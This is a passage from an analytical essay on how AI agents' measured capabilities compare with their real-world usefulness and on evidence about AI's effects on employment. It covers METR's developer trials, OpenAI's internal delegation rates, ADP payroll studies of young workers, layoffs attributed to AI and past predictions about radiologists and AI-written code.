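How useful a 49% success rate is depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a change takes an engineer four hours to write by hand, and the engineer needs half an hour to review the AI's version. If the AI's version is unusable 51% of the time and the engineer then starts from scratch, the average cost is 0.5 + 0.51 × 4, or about 2.5 hours, which saves more than a third. If the review takes two hours, the average cost is just over four hours and the AI saves nothing. In general, delegation pays only if the review takes less than *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that the work is acceptable and *h* is the time it takes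 to do by hand. (This is somewhat pessimistic, since a rejected change often needs only a small repair.)

FrontierCode covers one occupation, and a maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that the code will be easy to maintain in three years. But FrontierCode's score is much closer to what an employer needs to know than the percentage of tests passed.

### Randomised trials with developers

None of these tests measures whether people get more done with AI. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to find out. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

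The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much AI helps them.

The trial provides little evidence about developers who are new to a project, who have more to gain from a tool that can read the code for them. It is also out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, presents newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. METR estimated that AI cut the time developers took by 18% for those who had also taken part in the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

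METR no longer trusts the design, because AI has become useful enough to interfere with it. Some developers declined to take part, and others left out tasks they expected AI to speed up because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, with AI halving the time on five and making no difference to the rest. If the developer leaves out the first five, METR measures no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw estimate.

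Many developers also now run several agents at once. If someone starts three tasks at nine o'clock and finishes them all at noon, a study that times each task separately would record three hours for each and miss that all three were done in one morning. METR is looking at alternatives, such as automatically analysing transcripts of agents' work.

A forecast from the 2025 result that AI would still slow experienced developers down in 2026 would probably have been wrong. As AI improves, it also becomes harder to find developers who will work without it, so the most rigorous evidence may be hardest to collect when it matters most.

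### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can see how often agents succeed at the tasks their own employees give them. OpenAI published such figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

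The rates differ widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models (inference and serving code). Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, described the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.

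Such help was common earlier in the year. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents working with people finished more than 70% of tasks of that length, twice the unassisted rate. The September figures exclude tasks with unclear outcomes and rely on an AI classifier's judgments.

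OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not come only from better models. A shift towards easier work could produce most of it. Suppose all the tasks in March had been as hard for agents as inference code, where they succeeded 25% of the time. If researchers then switched 39% of their requests to work like monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, the overall rate would reach 46% without any improvement in the models. That is an extreme case, but some shift did occur, since the September report listed monitoring among the categories that had grown notably since January. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate within each band if the tasks also became harder to specify.

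Usage figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. A firm paying those prices would need the agents to be very productive.

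OpenAI also gave 101 people a hypothetical choice, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The choice covered a short period and the respondents believed the tools helped them, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many jobs AI can do. Developers in METR's study also believed the tools helped them when they were working more slowly. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

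Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It adds that the estimate weights each task by the human time it takes and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the work that researchers chose to hand over.

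In one case at OpenAI, agents took over part of a job. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their questions to agents instead, and one team stopped holding sessions and spent the time on other improvements. By the definitions used so far, this is task automation without job replacement.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

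A 27-hour time horizon seems hard to reconcile with agents finishing under half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and Naam's November essay examines this mismatch. He compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons he derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, it was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

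As a rough check, the table shows METR's curve fitted to OpenAI's two published bands, with the tasks in each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

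The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has barely grown, which also fits his claim that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than the forecasts assume. The gap is smaller at 50%. That horizon doubled about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6, and Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours is about 12 times as long, not 133 times.

The 80% figure is the less reliable of the two. Both bands contain only tasks longer than two hours, so the fitted curve has to extend more than three doublings below the data to reach 16 minutes. The benchmark figure that Naam uses also looks high. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September is hard to reconcile with METR's November figure of 27 hours, which is a 50% horizon, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

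Naam's essay ends with an addendum on three objections, one of which is that ECI may not be the right measure. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, had already pointed out that the intervals on the ECI scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ scores, so a given rise in ECI need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. This undermines any conversion from ECI to hours, and may be why the 26.7-hour figure was wrong. But the 12-fold gap at 50% success doesn't depend on ECI, so the objection doesn't affect it.

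Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam used. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November that Anthropic's ECI scores have been rising faster than OpenAI's since late 2025 and that it has now caught up and taken the lead. That could account for some of the difference between the ratios of 133 and 33, but not for the 33 itself, because the smaller ratio compares each company's models with their own benchmark results. A 33-fold lead would also be about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, which is far more than a company that recently caught up is likely to have.

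The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR intends its tasks to be solvable, but a researcher can ask for something that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If 30% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the agents would have finished 66% and 50% of the possible ones in the two bands. The implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 78 minutes, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 5.7 hours. METR's 50% horizon would still be almost five times as long as OpenAI's.

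Differences in timing don't fully explain the gap either. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier uses the session to estimate how long a person would take, possibly an experienced colleague. But ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the spread between skilled people would change METR's horizons by a factor of only 2.3. People also interrupt agents that might have finished on their own, which lowers OpenAI's rates by an unknown amount.

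A gap of this size fits METR's expectation that horizons span several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In its explanation of the measure, METR also notes that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. Naam adds evidence that the gap is large even in AI research, the field on which METR's tasks are modelled.

For a forecast about jobs, the success rate matters more than the argument over ratios. Suppose an employer wants agents to handle eight-hour tasks without help. If a 50% success rate is enough, extending the trend in OpenAI's figures gives a date of about summer 2027. If the employer needs 80%, the same method gives 2034. The later date deserves little trust, since it rests on the flat slope of the least reliable number in the table. But anyone who says that AI will do a day's work by next year should also say how often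 it will succeed.

### Ten steps in a row

Employers usually need AI to succeed at a task more than 80% of the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Jobs consist of long chains of steps, so small error rates add up quickly.

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ.

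| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time looks excellent in a one-step demonstration but fails 40% of ten-step jobs. Raising its accuracy to 99% adds only four points on a benchmark but cuts the failures on ten-step jobs to 10%. This is one reason a nearly saturated benchmark can hide large differences in how useful models are.

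Both assumptions can be wrong in ways that help the agent. If errors cluster, so that the agent gets every step wrong on one project in 20 and every step right on the rest, it finishes 95% of its projects with the same average error rate per step. The agent also finishes more projects if it can catch and correct its errors. If a test catches 80% of the errors at each step and the agent then gets one more try, with the same 95% chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and the agent completes ten steps 89% of the time. Software has many such tests, which is probably part of why agents have progressed further there than in work where errors are only discovered months later, such as a wrong tax code in a set of books.

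Google researchers tested consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries would get all five right 86% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with these errors than with errors on text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide its worst.

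The exam consists of single questions, so it can't show how models behave over a day of work. The researchers also chose questions that models had trouble with, so the 86% figure doesn't estimate how consistent the models are on ordinary requests. But inconsistency is a problem even if the average is good, because if a worker reads an invoice correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, someone has to check every invoice.

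Unreliable steps need not protect a job, since employers can redesign the work around them. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, agrees that an agent with a low success rate on any one task in a sequence can't be left to do the whole sequence, but argues that today's jobs took shape before AI and can change. Firms have a strong incentive to break them into less messy pieces and build new sequences in which AI is highly reliable at every step. A bookkeeping firm, for example, might stop accepting photographed receipts if AI couldn't read them reliably.

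Narayanan expects that some work will always be left for people. In a comment on Anthropic's 26%, he distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and both from automating a whole process. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to do the essential work in between, which is hard to write down. His precedent is software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers. Those teams have sped up only moderately, and the benefit to users is unclear. In Anthropic's own chart, work that AI does with full autonomy is still at 0%.

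His precedent covers about a year in one occupation, and the tools changed greatly during that time. But it shows that in software, automating a very high share of tasks has so far come with a much smaller change in what teams deliver. Someone who correctly forecast in 2025 that AI would write nearly all the code would have been wrong to conclude that companies would no longer need programmers.

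## Adoption and employment data

Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, points out that software developers' share of US employment is near its record high and rising. But the number of developers in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022. Whether AI seems to be taking jobs depends on which workers the data cover, how recent the data are, and how small a change they could show.

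### Payroll records

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at US firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of each occupation's work language models could affect.

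The study found no widespread job losses across all ages. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed of five groups of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

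The gap comes from a drop in hiring. Since 2022, fewer young people in exposed occupations have left or lost their jobs, but employers have also hired fewer young people into those occupations. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found in household and job-vacancy data that job-finding and job-switching rates fell more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others.

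A loss this concentrated barely affects national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of employment in the sample, spread over three and a half years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people mainly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising. This is the paper's most direct evidence about the mechanism, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

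Evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries, which exclude bonuses, overtime and shares. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower for the most exposed new graduates, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If a graduate takes a shop job instead of a software job, graduates' average earnings fall even if software salaries stay the same. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found 6.7% slower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Its figures cover whole occupations, so they could easily miss a loss confined to people under 26.

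The ADP result has changed because of both new data and new methods. Earlier versions reported an estimate adjusted for shocks to individual firms as the main result, which was 13% with data through July 2025 and 16% with data through September. The August 2026 version instead uses the simple comparison as its main result, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. The firm-adjusted estimates were sensitive to how the team processed the data, and their precision varies with the sample.

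### The dispute over causes

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, attribute the decline to interest rates. They show that job postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates, and then fell sharply, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Companies could hardly have reorganised their staff around AI by then, because OpenAI did not sell a corporate version of ChatGPT until August 2023, and late that year fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

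They also argue that the youngest age group shrinks automatically whenever hiring slows. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The occupation as a whole loses one age out of 44, or about 2.3%, as the oldest workers retire. A small general slowdown can therefore look like a collapse in entry-level work. This weakens the claim that AI does juniors' work in particular, but it doesn't explain why hiring slowed, and AI could be a cause.

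Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied in February that interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In the August version, young workers' employment growth was 17.9 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 17.8 points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries, so the adjustment may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work.

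The timing of the recent losses is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap kept widening until June 2026 even after rates stabilised and then fell. As Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The pandemic can't account for all of the decline either. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others until mid-2020, when their relative position was 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below that level.

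When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference shrank to 9 points and was only marginally significant. The payroll data cannot show which estimate is better. The smaller one is better if something other than AI, such as worse schooling, has hurt young graduates since the pandemic. But if AI is good at precisely what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger one is better.

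The two sides may be explaining different years. Interest rates are a plausible cause of the fall in 2022, and AI is a plausible cause of part of the widening since then. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that once Brynjolfsson's team added controls, losses among entry-level workers were not notable until 2024. By then AI was more capable and more companies were using it.

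It is also unclear how large the effect is outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points less in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so chance does not explain the disagreement. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The ADP figure is therefore a fair guide to entry-level office work but probably too high for the whole economy.

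### Household and occupational statistics

The US government's monthly household survey asks people whether they have a job and what it is. SIEPR used it to update a comparison by the Economic Innovation Group (2025), a think tank. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of exposed workers out of work, unemployment should have risen faster among the most exposed.

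This comparison can't detect the loss that the payroll records show. Government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked and fails to become a junior developer isn't counted as an unemployed developer. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, but that figure covers graduates in all fields, and the rise has several possible causes.

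Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the mix of occupations. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reports broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to August 2025. The method can detect only fairly large losses. If the most exposed fifth of jobs lost 5% of its workers and the rest stayed the same, its share of employment would fall only from 20% to 19.2%, and ordinary shifts between industries could hide that. If employers in an occupation replaced junior hires with senior ones, the mix wouldn't change at all.

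Results also depend on which occupations count as exposed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that measures of exposure do not fully agree, and that many occupations rank differently on how much AI could affect them than on how much their workers use it. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to combine the two by weighting what models could do by what people use them for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures and still found that young workers' employment had fallen by 10–13% in the most exposed group.

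### Linked records in Denmark

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses survey data on which workers use AI, whereas the American researchers infer AI use from occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in users' earnings and hours with changes in non-users', a method called difference-in-differences.

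*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a revised version of an earlier paper, rules out effects larger than 2% for workers and workplaces two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers did create new tasks, such as overseeing AI and integrating it into other systems, and some AI users moved to better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. In a 2026 RFBerlin publication of the same title, Humlum writes that "headline employment and wage numbers will miss the transformation already underway".

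A limit of 2% makes a large effect on Danish chatbot users before 2025 very unlikely. However, the method compares users with non-users, so it misses losses that both groups share. If chatbots let every marketing department in Denmark cut 5% of its staff, chosen without regard to who used a chatbot, both groups would lose equally and the estimated effect would be zero. The data also end before companies had the agents that do most of the delegated work described in the previous section.

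### What firms say

Estimates of how many firms use AI range widely, because surveys ask different people different questions. SIEPR collects the main ones:

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| A representative sample of US firms (Census Bureau) | About 20% of firms use AI |
| A representative sample of US households | Over 40% of employed people use generative AI at work |
| Clients of Ramp, a company that manages business spending | Over 50% pay for AI |
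| Executives of US firms | Over 80% of employees use AI at work |

Ramp's clients include many technology firms, which raises its adoption figure. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using AI is lower than the share of workers employed at those firms. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to any AI use, so its figures from before and after that date show a jump caused by the change in wording.

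Most firms report no effect on headcount so far. In the Census survey, 5% of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. These surveys show the direction of changes better than their size. If ten firms each hired one extra person and ten others each cut 100 jobs, the survey would show equal numbers of gains and losses despite a net loss of 990 jobs.

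SIEPR cites a study by Ramp's economists in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, with most of the growth at firms that spent the most per employee. Growing firms have more money for software, so AI may have contributed little to the growth. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that buying AI usually leads to prompt job cuts.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

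Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, 21% of all cuts in that period and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

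November's figure was more than 16 times October's. AI's usefulness did not increase that much in a month, and a few large announcements probably account for most of the jump. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, about a fifth of the month's total came from a plan that will take four more years to carry out.

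Employers also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. SIEPR says that some layoffs seem to come from over-hiring during the pandemic, and others from a wish to free up cash for AI investment. In the latter case, AI has led to job cuts but isn't doing the work of the people dismissed. Shareholders may also prefer to hear about automation than about weak sales. SIEPR lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the sceptics, and he has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which is that an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes.

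The layoff count can also be too low. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effect shows up more in merged roles and in positions that companies never fill, which go unannounced. If the payroll evidence is right that the losses come from reduced hiring, a count of layoffs would miss them.

Even taken at face value, 142,393 cuts are about 0.09% of roughly 160 million US jobs. Total announced cuts fell 41% from 2025, but much of that drop came from the end of an unusual wave of federal government cuts. Excluding government, cuts fell by a bit under a quarter. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives US unemployment in October as 4.1%.

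### How small a loss each source would show

A study that finds no effect rules out only effects large enough for it to detect. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. The table applies that rule to the payroll data and the American Community Survey. The detectable effect sizes for unemployment and the occupational mix are rough guesses based on the monthly household survey's sample of about 60,000 homes.

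| Source | Newest data | Smallest effect it would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | June 2026, published in August | A 10-point gap for workers aged 22–25; 8–9 points for older groups |
| American Community Survey | 2024 | A 5-point gap for young workers |
| Unemployment by exposure (SIEPR) | 2026 | About 1 point more unemployment in exposed jobs |
| Occupational mix (Budget Lab at Yale) | August 2025 | A loss of about 5% of exposed jobs |
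| Danish records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Late 2024, current version March 2026 | A 2% difference between users and non-users |
| Census survey of firms | Every two weeks | Direction only |
| Announced layoffs (Challenger) | November 2026, published 3 December | Any size, but only what employers announce |

The payroll row matters most for experienced workers. "No comparable gap" does not rule out a loss of several points among exposed workers in their thirties and forties, which would be hundreds of thousands of jobs nationally. But an 8-point gap is small compared with many predictions. If AI had removed a fifth of experienced accountants' or lawyers' jobs by June 2026, the payroll records would almost certainly show it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates these figures monthly, so a sudden loss that large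 would show up within a few months.

Slower sources can mislead readers who mistake the publication date for the date of the evidence. Someone who cites the Danish paper in December 2026 is describing how Danes used chatbots two years earlier. At the pace METR measured, time horizons would have doubled more than six times since then.

### Why capability does not turn directly into fewer jobs

SIEPR reports that most businesses are still trying AI out, and those using it usually confine it to one or two functions. Even when a model can do the work, someone has to check the output and take responsibility for mistakes. In the medical trials SIEPR reviews, software that writes doctors' notes saves a little time but occasionally makes mistakes, so physicians still have to oversee it.

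Using AI well can also require the skill it is supposed to replace. Researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, and the less skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it. They had followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, while the more skilled ones chose suggestions that did. An employer who replaces an experienced bookkeeper with a novice using AI may also get worse results.

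Reorganisation is the slowest part of adoption. Iscenko and Curto Millet write that before a company can replace staff, it needs security guarantees, connections to existing systems, new workflows and people who know how to set them up. Firms spent heavily on personal computers in the 1980s, but the returns did not show until the late 1990s, after companies had also bought new software, retrained workers and reorganised. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that short-run data are a poor basis for confident conclusions in either direction.

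Some tasks stay with people, and new ones appear. Smith says that instead of writing code, software engineers now decide what to ask for, check that the AI has produced it, and fit the result into products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from practice and can't easily write down.

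Whether the time saved leads to job losses then depends on demand, as it did with the radiologists. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers and 100 clients, and each client's books take ten hours a month. If AI takes over 60% of those hours, each bookkeeper can serve 2.5 times as many clients, and employment falls only if the number of clients grows by a smaller factor. If checking the AI's work takes two hours per client, each client still needs six human hours, and each bookkeeper can serve only 1.67 times as many clients as before.

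| Clients afterwards | Bookkeepers needed, no checking | Bookkeepers needed, two hours' checking per client |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 150 | 6 | 9 |
| 167 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 250 | 10 | 15 |

With 150 clients, the same model eliminates four of the firm's jobs or one, depending on how much checking its work needs. But the number of clients also depends on the firm's price. If wages are half of the firm's costs, cutting them by 60% lets it lower its fees by 30% (ignoring what the AI costs). For a 30% cut to bring in 2.5 times as many clients, every 1% off the price would have to raise demand by about 2.6%. That seems unlikely for bookkeeping, which most businesses already buy or do themselves because the law requires it. It's more plausible for custom software, which many small firms want and can't afford. Employment could therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with identical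 exposure.

### Large losses within a year

By the same arithmetic, a large loss within a single year is unlikely. An occupation's loss is roughly the share of its workers whose employers reorganise that year, times the share of those workers they cut. If firms with 15% of all bookkeepers reorganise in 2027 and each cuts 40% of its bookkeepers, as in the example with 150 clients and no checking, the occupation loses 6%. For it to lose half its jobs in a year, with demand unchanged and no checking, firms with 83% of all bookkeepers would have to finish reorganising that year. Firms that shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, as the payroll records suggest they are doing, also can't shrink faster than people leave.

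These lags may be shorter for AI agents, which require less new equipment and reorganisation. Factories had to be rebuilt to use electricity, and companies had to buy computers. A company can subscribe to an AI agent that works with its existing software and can do some of the reorganising itself. Humlum calls chatbots the fastest technology adoption in recent history, and nearly all the employment studies cover chatbots rather than agents. The rise in OpenAI's success rates during 2026 suggests that agents are improving quickly.

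New companies don't have to reorganise. According to the Carnegie Endowment, people alarmed about AI and jobs worry that competition from "AI-first businesses" could accelerate layoffs. Such a firm could take clients from an older one that never adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI-native start-ups are leaner and employ more senior people, but their payroll panel would miss these firms because it includes only companies that have existed since at least 2021.

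Neither argument is strong enough to produce a narrow forecast, but they affect some claims more than others. Employers need months or years to reorganize work before they can do without existing staff, which slows any fall in total employment even if agents improve faster than expected. They can stop advertising for juniors without any preparation, because they expect AI to be good enough next year. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations widened by about four points in the year to June 2026. A forecast that it will widen again in 2027 extends a trend, whereas a forecast that AI will remove a fifth of all office jobs that year assumes employers will start doing something that none of the data yet show.

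## Dated public predictions about AI and jobs

Some of the best-known predictions about AI and work are old enough to check. Most are one person's remarks on a stage or in an interview, with no probability attached, so nobody can score them the way Epoch AI scored AI Digest's survey. Like case reports in medicine, they can show that something happens, and sometimes why, but not how often.

### Radiologists, 2016

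Hinton made his prediction about radiologists at a conference in Toronto in 2016. Retellings often give only the five-year deadline, but The New Republic also quotes him as saying, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." His deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but whether the advice was right also depended on what else radiologists do, how regulators would respond and how many scans doctors would order. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected.

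Hinton's prediction was at best too early. In 2025, most radiology models could detect only one condition in one type of image, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Hinton conceded that year that he had overestimated the speed of change, though he still thought he had the direction right, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The five-year deadline clearly passed without the change he expected. The ten-year deadline is harder to judge because he never said whether software had to beat radiologists on particular questions or on any scan that came in.

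Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists did worse. The number of practising US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and employers had 7,469 open positions in May, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Average pay was 48% higher in 2025 than in 2015, though most of the increase was inflation. If American hospitals had followed the advice from 2017, four or five years of graduates would now be missing, because training takes five or six years. At about 1,100 people a year, that is roughly 4,400 to 5,500 radiologists, on top of today's vacancies.

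Gans thinks radiology should make people more confident that other jobs will survive, because it looked like an obvious target and has survived. But radiology has some unusual protections that bookkeeping, for example, lacks. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and demand for scans is growing as the population ages.

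### Ninety per cent of the code, 2025

In March 2025 Amodei described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was more careful about the next step, saying that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. He also said that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, until AI eventually took over those parts too.

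The deadline was September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant the whole industry, he was wrong. In October 2025, Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and put AI's share of committed code at 42%. The share has since grown, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), which draws on more than 400 companies, and a survey of over 15,000 developers by JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software.

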